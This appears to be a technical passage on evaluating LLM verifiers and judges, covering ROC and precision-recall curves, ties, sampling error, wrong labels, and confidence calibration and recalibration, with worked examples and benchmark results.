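| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is a point on the curve, with the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and straight lines join the points. The curve for a verifier that scores at random would follow the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

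Of the eight thresholds that accept anything, only 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4 are worth using. A threshold of 0.7 accepts more valid solutions than 0.9 does and no more invalid ones. It is also better than 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.4 is better than 0.3 and 0.1.

The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the fraction of valid-invalid pairs in which the valid solution has the higher score, with each tie counting as half. There are 25 such pairs here. The valid solution at 0.95 outscores all five invalid ones, the two at 0.9 each outscore four and tie one, the one at 0.7 outscores four, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The total is 5 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2 = 20, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

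Even with an AUROC of 0.80, a user who can't tolerate any false acceptances has to set the threshold above 0.9, which keeps only one valid solution in five. This is because the verifier scored one invalid solution at 0.9. Without that solution, a threshold of 0.7 would keep four of the five valid solutions and accept no invalid ones.

### Precision and the base rate

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. The table gives precision for the same ten solutions and for a batch in which the verifier has the same error rates but only 10% of solutions are valid.

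| Threshold | Recall | Precision, 50% valid | Precision, 10% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 57% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 63% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 56% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The ROC curve is identical for both batches, because neither of its rates depends on the base rate. Precision does, so most of the precision-recall curve drops. (The 100% in the first row rests on a single accepted solution, so it is weak evidence.)

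Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the baseline for a precision-recall curve, the precision of a random classifier, equals the base rate. This is 0.5 for a balanced set but 0.09 when invalid cases outnumber valid ones ten to one. Precision-recall curves from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable. A developer who tests on a balanced set should recompute precision for the base rate expected in use.

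Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall plot for imbalanced data because readers tend to see a low false acceptance rate on a ROC plot and assume that most accepted cases are valid. That is a good reason to look at precision. But *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that having a rare class doesn't by itself make the area under the precision-recall curve a better way to compare models, although many researchers have claimed that it does.

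Their argument concerns which ranking mistakes each area penalises. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision, found by setting the threshold at each valid solution's score in turn and averaging the results. For the ten solutions it is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0.625) / 5, or 0.785. Now consider two possible improvements to the verifier:

| Change | AUROC | Average precision |
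|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.785 |
| Lower the invalid solution at 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.885 |
| Swap the invalid solution at 0.5 with the valid one at 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.803 |

AUROC rises equally for both changes, while average precision rises over five times as much when the mistake near the top is fixed. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend on which mistakes are harmful, regardless of class balance. Average precision suits someone who releases only the top-scoring solutions. It is a poor guide for someone screening for rare discoveries, who most needs to avoid giving a valid solution a low score, even though people tend to recommend it for such imbalanced data.

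Average precision can also favour one part of a test set. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly picked whichever reshuffling of the scores gave the largest area under the precision-recall curve. The ranking improved in the 5% group but got worse in the 1% group. Similarly, picking a verifier by average precision on a mix of easy and hard problems may favour one that does well on the easy problems, which have most of the valid solutions.

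When one verifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve rank the two verifiers the same way. The two areas can rank them differently when the ROC curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such measures, adds that precision-recall curves estimated from small or very imbalanced samples are imprecise.

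### Two meanings of recall

Some papers treat an error as the positive result, which reverses most of the vocabulary.

| Term | If valid solutions are positive | If errors are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of valid solutions accepted | share of invalid solutions rejected |
| False positive rate | share of invalid solutions accepted | share of valid solutions rejected |
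| Precision | share of accepted solutions that are valid | share of rejected solutions that are invalid |

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, with incorrect reasoning steps as the positive class. This is the share of correct steps that the verifier flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. It is therefore a false rejection rate, although it would be a false acceptance rate under the usual convention of treating correct steps as the positive class.

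AUROC is the same whether valid or invalid solutions are the positive class, provided the score is reversed along with the labels. Average precision can change substantially. With 10% of solutions valid, the verifier in the example has an average precision of 0.39 at finding valid solutions and 0.97 at finding invalid ones.

### Equal areas, different verifiers

Verifiers with the same AUROC can suit opposite purposes. The table adds two invented verifiers to the one above. Each list runs from highest score to lowest, with V for a valid solution and I for an invalid one.

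| Ranking | AUROC | Valid accepted with no false acceptances | Invalid rejected with no false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| V V V V I I I I I V | 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| I V V V V V I I I I | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The ten solutions above | 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first verifier is better for someone who releases answers without further checks, and the second is better for someone who passes candidates to experts and must avoid losing a valid one.

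Real models can also have nearly the same AUROC but perform very differently at strict thresholds. In *SPARC* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the author of spoken text, language models scored possible matches. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.790 and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.789. When the threshold let through 1% of false matches, GPT-5-mini accepted 27.7% of true matches and Llama accepted 13.3%. At 0.1%, the figures were 12.1% and 1.1%.

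A system with a very high AUROC can still reject most true matches when its false acceptance rate has to be very low. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), on biometric systems, describes a speaker recognition system with an AUROC of 0.975 that accepted only 45.3% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.1%. The AUROC can stay high because false acceptance rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. These low rates can matter most in practice, for instance when a system keeps drawing samples until one passes.

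The remedy is to set a limit on the error rate that the user cares about and report the other error rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* does this with three limits on false rejections. The figures below are the shares of invalid Putnam100 solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected at each limit.

| Limit on false rejections | Voting | OSVerify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5% | 72.1% | 43.6 points |
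| 5% | 58.1% | 82.9% | 24.8 points |
| 10% | 75.4% | 86.6% | 11.2 points |

How much OSVerify improves on voting depends heavily on the limit set on false rejections, and the area under the curve would hide this. A user whose stricter limit is on false acceptances needs the false rejection rate at a fixed false acceptance rate instead.

AUROC also doesn't show where on the curve a verifier operates by default. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that, for this reason, two models with the same AUROC can need different remedies. If one is only too lenient, moving its threshold may be enough. AUROC doesn't depend on whether scores are accurate as probabilities, either. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested two verifiers on the Omni-MATH problems. The verifiers had AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.883, but the average gap between confidence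 and accuracy was 0.12 for one and 0.22 for the other.

### Ties and coarse scores

In the ten-solution example, two valid solutions and one invalid one share a score of 0.9, so a threshold must accept all three or none. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe three ways to draw the ROC curve across such a tie. Counting the valid solutions first gives an AUROC of 0.84, counting the invalid one first gives 0.76, and drawing a sloping line across the tie gives 0.80. They report that plotting software normally uses either the sloping line or the pessimistic order, with invalid solutions first, so two programs can give different areas for the same scores.

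Points along the sloping line can be reached only by accepting tied solutions at random. Accepting each solution at 0.9 with probability one half would give a true positive rate of 40% and a false acceptance rate of 10%, on average. On a precision-recall plot, the path between two such points is curved. The same random rule accepts two valid solutions and half an invalid one on average, for a precision of about 80%, while a straight line would give 87.5%.

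Ties are a serious problem when a verifier uses only a few distinct scores, as many did in *HALLMARK*. Suppose a verifier's highest score is 0.99, and it gives that score to 40% of valid solutions and 3% of invalid ones. The only threshold that keeps the false acceptance rate at or below 1% is one that accepts nothing. Software that reads the value off the sloping line between ROC points will still report a true positive rate of about 13% at that limit. *SPARC* warns that coarse scores may account for part of Llama's poor results at strict limits.

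If the verifier gives only an accept or reject verdict, the ROC curve has a single point joined to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under it is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Reducing the ten scores to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60, although the underlying judgments are the same.

Ties are common. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues got far fewer ties by increasing the rating scale from 9 levels to 99, except when they kept only the most likely rating. Most of the coarse methods were about as accurate as the probability-weighted average when there was no tie, so ties explained most of their disadvantage.

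### False alarms in financial statements

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows how misleading one error rate can be without the other. It tests whether language models can tell if a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement are consistent with one another. Panda took statements from 43 large American companies and made faulty copies by altering one figure in each. Fourteen models judged the same 43 sound sets and 62 faulty ones, using a prompt that listed accounting relationships to check. Errors are the positive class, so "recall" here means the share of faulty sets caught.

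| Model | Faulty sets caught | Sound sets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 75.2% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |

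Twelve of the fourteen models caught at least 87% of the errors, so false alarms distinguish them much better than recall does. Seven models flagged everything, which puts them in the top-right corner of the ROC plot, on the diagonal that represents random guessing. Their F1 scores are still higher than that of Gemma, which has the second-largest gap between the rate of errors caught and the rate of false alarms. On the full benchmark, where almost every set contains an error, flagging everything would be 97.8% accurate.

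Most of the false alarms that Panda examined came from correct arithmetic. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the statement because it gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Of the model's 41 false alarms, 39 were real but harmless discrepancies of this kind. The prompt's checklist included simplified subtotals, which may have encouraged these false alarms, so these rates depend on the prompt as much as on the models.

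Each model gave only a verdict, so its results are a single point, which isn't enough to tell whether a stricter standard for flagging errors would have helped the models that flagged everything. It might not have, because harmless discrepancies appear in both sound and faulty statements.

The perfect score also depended partly on the test material. Some altered figures had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

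### Sampling error

A verifier can make no errors on a small test set and still have a substantial error rate. Suppose it rejects none of 50 valid solutions. If its true false rejection rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^50, which falls to 5% when r is 5.8%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 4% or 5% remains quite possible. Dividing 3 by the number of valid solutions approximates this upper limit. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 valid solutions with no false rejections, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

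Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 sound sets, and Panda gives an upper limit of 8.2% for its false-alarm rate. This is higher than the shortcut's 7% mainly because Panda uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Small samples also restrict which false acceptance limits a developer can test. Putnam100 has 58 invalid solutions, so accepting one raises the false acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points, and the test can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. Several solutions to one problem add less information than the same number of solutions to different problems, because the verifier may misjudge them all for the same reason. Hard2Verify's 200 solutions cover only 79 problems. Resampling whole problems gives a more realistic margin of error than resampling individual solutions.

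Comparing two verifiers on the same solutions takes fewer examples than measuring either one precisely, because only the cases where exactly one is right affect the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 differed in this way on 41 of Panda's 105 sets, and Claude was right on all 41, which chance can't plausibly explain. Most of the differences between the other models were too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

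### Wrong labels and borrowed thresholds

A larger sample doesn't fix wrong labels, and the strict ends of the curve are especially sensitive to them. Suppose the valid solution that scored 0.4 in the ten-solution example turns out to be invalid. Correcting that label raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, even though the verifier hasn't changed. The share of invalid solutions that the verifier can reject without losing a valid one rises from 40% to 83%.

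Developers often find wrong labels by rechecking cases where the verifier disagreed with the label. Checking only those cases biases the result, because every correction counts in the verifier's favour, while mistakes shared by the verifier and the label stay hidden. OSVerify avoided this on Hard2Verify by re-examining all 200 solutions. Some cases have no right label. Panda excluded 119 faulty sets from the full benchmark because the altered figure didn't appear in the text a model would see.

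The main OSVerify results use thresholds chosen on the test data, which can overstate a verifier's performance. The experimenters also tested GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier on Putnam100, with thresholds set using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems.

| Method | Target for false rejection | Invalid rejected, threshold from test data | Invalid rejected, threshold from other problems | False rejections in the second case |
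|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 5% | 38.4% | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| Voting | 10% | 45.5% | 29.3% | 1 of 50 |
| OSVerify | 5% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 2 of 50 |
| OSVerify | 10% | 77.9% | 81.0% | 3 of 50 |

The experimenters used a cautious rule, designed to keep the true false rejection rate under the target with 90% confidence. Voting collapsed at the 5% target because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16, so no threshold could reject anything and still satisfy the rule. Part of voting's loss comes from that caution, so the drop overstates the effect of tuning on test data. OSVerify's figures rose slightly, but redrawing the votes can change them by at least as much, so the increase means little.

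## How well a verifier's confidence tracks correctness

The cost-based threshold rule works only if a verifier's scores are accurate as probabilities, and often they are not.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups verdicts into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. If a bin holds 100 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 80 are correct, its point lies 0.15 below the diagonal, so the verifier is overconfident in that bin.

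Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The bin holds a tenth of the verdicts, so it adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the ECE.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and it can be computed without bins. In this bin, the confidence is 0.95 and 80% of the verdicts are correct. Each correct verdict contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.1825. A confidence of 0.80 would have given an average of 0.16, the lowest possible with a single confidence value for the whole bin. The difference of 0.0225, or 0.15², is the penalty for miscalibration. The remaining 0.16 is there because the verifier gives correct and wrong verdicts the same confidence.

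A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, models stated their confidence while writing each proof. At one setting, an external verifier accepted 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, and the model's calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) was only 2.0%. A model that gave every proof a confidence of about 2% would do as well. GPT-5.6 Sol looked worse calibrated at its highest setting, with an error of 10.8%, although the verifier accepted 18.1% of its proofs.

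The choice of bins also affects ECE. Overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin can cancel out, and bins with few verdicts show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If a perfectly calibrated verifier gives ten verdicts at 0.80, their accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average.

### Confidence in a verdict and the probability of validity

When a verifier rejects a solution with a confidence of 0.95, it gives the solution a 5% chance of being valid. The cost rule applies to that 5%, not to the confidence in the verdict. Checking only whether confidence in verdicts matches accuracy can hide serious miscalibration, because overconfidence in one kind of verdict can offset underconfidence in the other.

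A verifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be overconfident when it accepts solutions. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.95. It accepts 100 solutions, of which 80 are valid, and rejects 900, of which 870 are invalid. It is right 950 times, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. But only 80% of the solutions it accepts are valid. A separate reliability diagram for acceptances would show this overconfidence.

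A verifier's confidence can also track correctness well on some kinds of cases but poorly on others. The judge panel in *Cherry-pick Override* had an ECE of 0.07 on 100 claims whose evidence clearly pointed one way. When the evidence conflicted, the panel wrongly took a side 28 times. Its confidence in those verdicts averaged 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on the clear claims. None of the tested thresholds removed the unwarranted verdicts without also removing correct ones.

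### Overconfidence by method

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to pick the better response in each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, where one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. The researchers measured each model's confidence by asking for a number from 0 to 100 and by counting how many of ten sampled verdicts agreed with the majority. For eight of the models, they also used the probability of the token naming the chosen response. The last three columns give the ECE in percentage points, and the accuracy comes from the runs in which the models stated their confidence.

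| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement over 10 samples | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | not measured |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 14 | not measured |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated samples for nine of the 14 models. Agreement is a poor guide to correctness when a model keeps repeating the same choice. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and ECE imply that its ten samples agreed about 99% of the time on average, although the majority was right on only 64% of pairs. Agreement had the lower ECE for DeepSeek-R1, for two smaller models distilled from it, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Nemo.

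The size of the overconfidence is less certain than its direction. Several models scored well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing on pairs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports accuracies of 54% to 84% for the 32 judges whose verdicts come with the same benchmark. Some of the low accuracies may therefore reflect how Tian and colleagues ran or scored the test, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are. Judging pairs also differs from accepting or rejecting a single solution.

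The best way to measure a model's confidence has long depended on the model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities on trivia and science questions. Claude 1's answer probabilities were calibrated about as well as GPT-3.5's or better, but its stated confidences were worse. Claude 2's stated confidences were consistently better calibrated than its answer probabilities.

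### Measurements on newer models

More recent models can be much better calibrated, but they vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

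| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. The strongest models were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they tended to state 25% but guessed right more often than that.

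These models were rating their own answers, which may not predict how well they rate other people's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give an answer higher confidence when the prompt presents it as their own rather than the user's, whether or not it is right. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. A developer who uses a model to check its own work could try presenting the solution as someone else's.

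One newer judge's confidence does separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), it was correct on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9 and on 67.7% of the other 1,106. Confidence was least informative on JudgeBench, which was built to contain subtle errors. The AUROC for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones was 0.73 there, compared with 0.88 on RewardBench (a benchmark of response pairs) and 0.83 on HaluEval (a test of detecting made-up content).

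### Probes on the verifier's hidden states

A developer with access to a model's internals can also train a probe to predict whether the model's verdict is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did this for judges that reason before choosing the better of two responses. They fitted a linear function to the judge's last-token activations from a layer near the middle of the network, minimising the Brier score. They trained the probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half on questions with objectively correct answers and half on human preferences.

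The table shows the ECE for two of the judges. The first dataset is the held-out part of the objective questions (PPE Correctness), and the probe was not trained on any examples from the other two datasets.

| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement over 10 samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
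| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did best on the first two datasets and worst on RewardBench. These judges get 89% and 94% of RewardBench pairs right, so their usually high confidence is close to their actual accuracy there. The probe was trained on harder examples and gave probabilities that were too low.

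The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 4,000 labels, while the other methods used none. Its advantage might shrink if the developer used the same labels to correct the stated confidences.

The probe also improved calibration far more than ranking. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.71 for Qwen 32B, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. For Llama 70B, both methods scored 0.58, and for GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 for stated confidence. A user who switched to the probe would get more accurate probabilities but little improvement in the available tradeoffs between false acceptance and false rejection. Scores based on the highest token probabilities did worse for most judges, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, which would be expected if the tokens mostly repeat a conclusion already reached in the written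 reasoning.

Studies disagree about how well agreement between samples works as a measure of confidence. Radharapu and colleagues found that it made Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, while Tian and colleagues found it better than stated confidence for several reasoning models. The best method also depends on the task. On human preferences, Qwen 32B had an ECE of 0.065 with agreement, 0.077 with the probe and 0.194 with stated confidence, but on objective questions agreement was the worst of the three. Developers should therefore compare the methods on labelled examples from the intended task.

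### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration uses labelled solutions to fit a map from the verifier's raw score s to a more accurate probability. The common methods work with the log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). In the formulas below, σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

new score = σ(logit(s) / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a temperature, T. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues used a T of 2.5.

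Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

In Platt scaling, the parameter a stretches or squeezes the scale, and b moves all the scores up or down. Shifting the scores with b can fix a verifier that gives 0.5 to solutions that are usually invalid, which temperature scaling can't do because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

Suppose 80% of the solutions scored 0.95 are valid. The log-odds of 0.95 are ln 19, or 2.94, and those of 0.80 are ln 4, or 1.39, so temperature scaling needs T = 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.12 to map 0.95 to 0.80. If only 30% of the solutions scored 0.5 are also valid, Platt scaling can match both figures, with a = 0.76 and b = −0.85.

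| Raw score | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Developers usually choose the numbers that minimise the log loss over all the labelled solutions, rather than matching two points exactly. The log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

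Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, without using a formula. It merges neighbouring groups whenever they are out of order. Suppose a verifier scores ten solutions at each of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 4, 6, 5 and 9 of them are valid, respectively. The middle two groups are out of order, so the method merges them, and the new scores are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90.

More flexible calibration methods need more labels. Temperature scaling fits one number and can work with a couple of dozen labelled solutions or fewer. Platt scaling fits two, so it needs enough valid and invalid solutions across the range of scores. Isotonic regression estimates each step from the solutions that fall in it. A step based on 20 solutions, 16 of them valid, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so ten steps of that precision would take about 200 labels.

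### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with positive a are both strictly increasing, so they keep the solutions in the same order and leave the ROC curve unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 on the temperature-scaled score accepts exactly the same solutions as a threshold of 0.95 on the raw score.

After temperature scaling, the user can apply a cost-based threshold directly to the scores. A threshold of 0.9 on the scaled scores corresponds to a raw score of about 0.991. Applying 0.9 to the raw scores instead would mean accepting solutions with as little as a 74% chance of being valid.

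Isotonic regression can lose operating points, because it gives merged groups the same score. In the example, no threshold on the new scores can accept the solutions originally scored 0.8 without accepting those scored 0.7. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, saw average AUROC fall from 0.611 to 0.589 with isotonic regression. It fell by a similar amount with Platt scaling, because the slope *a* was close to zero in a fifth of their fits, which made nearly all the scores the same.

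### Using a map in another domain

Afrin and Shihab mainly asked whether a map fitted in one domain works in another. In their main experiment, eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judged 40 answers in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge. Each model stated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested them on 24 answers from another. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 separate labelled answers from the domain being tested.

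The results below are averages over 448 combinations of judge, source domain and target domain. The full audit covered 1,176 combinations, including more judges and answers from a second model.

| Map | Labelled answers from | Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | one other domain | 0.336 | 33% |
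| Temperature scaling | one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | the target domain (16 labels) | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | the target domain (16 labels) | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target domain were more useful than 24 from another domain. But only the last method beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a judge would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5, and it did so by very little. Temperature scaling seems to have helped here mostly by pulling badly overconfident scores towards 0.5. The scores had an average AUROC of 0.61, so they did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

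Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved judges' Brier scores, while scaling fitted in another domain worsened them, especially for the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299 without scaling, 0.317 with scaling from another domain and 0.181 with scaling from target labels. The corresponding scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 0.232, 0.284 and 0.180. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

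A calibration map fitted on other domains can also make decisions worse while making probabilities more accurate on average. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on the other seven domains and accepted answers with a recalibrated score of at least 0.5. The share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728, even though the same method had lowered the Brier score in the main comparison.

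The difference between domains in the share of correct answers was a poor predictor of such failures. Its correlation with the harm from a borrowed Platt map was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab use an example to show why this difference can mislead. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75 in each of two domains. In the first, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the second, these percentages are reversed. Both domains have the same distribution of scores and the same share of correct answers, but every score in the second is wrong by 0.5.

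Without labels from the new domain, no method can tell these two cases apart unless it assumes something about how the domains are related. A common approach gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new domain. This made no difference in the audit, because questions in different domains had so little in common that the weights came out almost equal. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test for proving that a borrowed map has failed, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the failures in simulations. They recommend using the labels to fit a new map instead.

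### Calibrating a panel of judges

A developer with a panel of judges can use labels to decide which judges to keep or to learn how much weight to give each one. Li compared these approaches on four benchmarks of response pairs. Li used half of each benchmark to estimate the judges' accuracies, combine their verdicts into a probability, and recalibrate that probability with beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. Li then measured log loss, where lower is better, on the other half.

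| Benchmark | Judges | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Before recalibration, dropping the weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the five best judges picked the right response 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel of 38, and had half the log loss. After recalibration, the full panel had lower log loss in every comparison except the one with the ten best judges on LLMBar. On JudgeBench, it also did better than a panel of one judge from each of nine model families.

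Li's explanation is that a weak judge can still provide information. Suppose valid and invalid solutions are equally common, and a judge that is right 80% of the time accepts a solution. The odds that the solution is valid are then 4 to 1. A second judge is right only 30% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first's. It rejects 70% of valid solutions and 30% of invalid ones, so if it rejects this solution, the odds rise to 4 × 0.7 / 0.3, or 9.3 to 1, and the probability of validity rises from 80% to 90%. If it accepts, the probability falls to 63%. In this model, only a judge that is right exactly half the time provides no information.

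Someone who knew exactly how the judges' verdicts relate to the truth would never do worse, on average, by seeing more verdicts, because they could ignore the useless ones. In practice, developers have to estimate those relationships from limited labels, and Li advises removing judges that often fail to give a readable verdict or are reliably worse than chance.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Recalibration raised the JudgeBench panel's accuracy from 74% to almost 100%, and did the same for simple vote counts. A recalibration map that keeps scores in nearly the same order would not normally do this. Most likely, nearly all the items had the same correct label, so the map could reach this accuracy by giving every item a probability near 1. If so, the small differences in log loss are weak evidence of which panel would do better on a mix of valid and invalid solutions.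 The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still holds, but a developer should test it on data with balanced labels.

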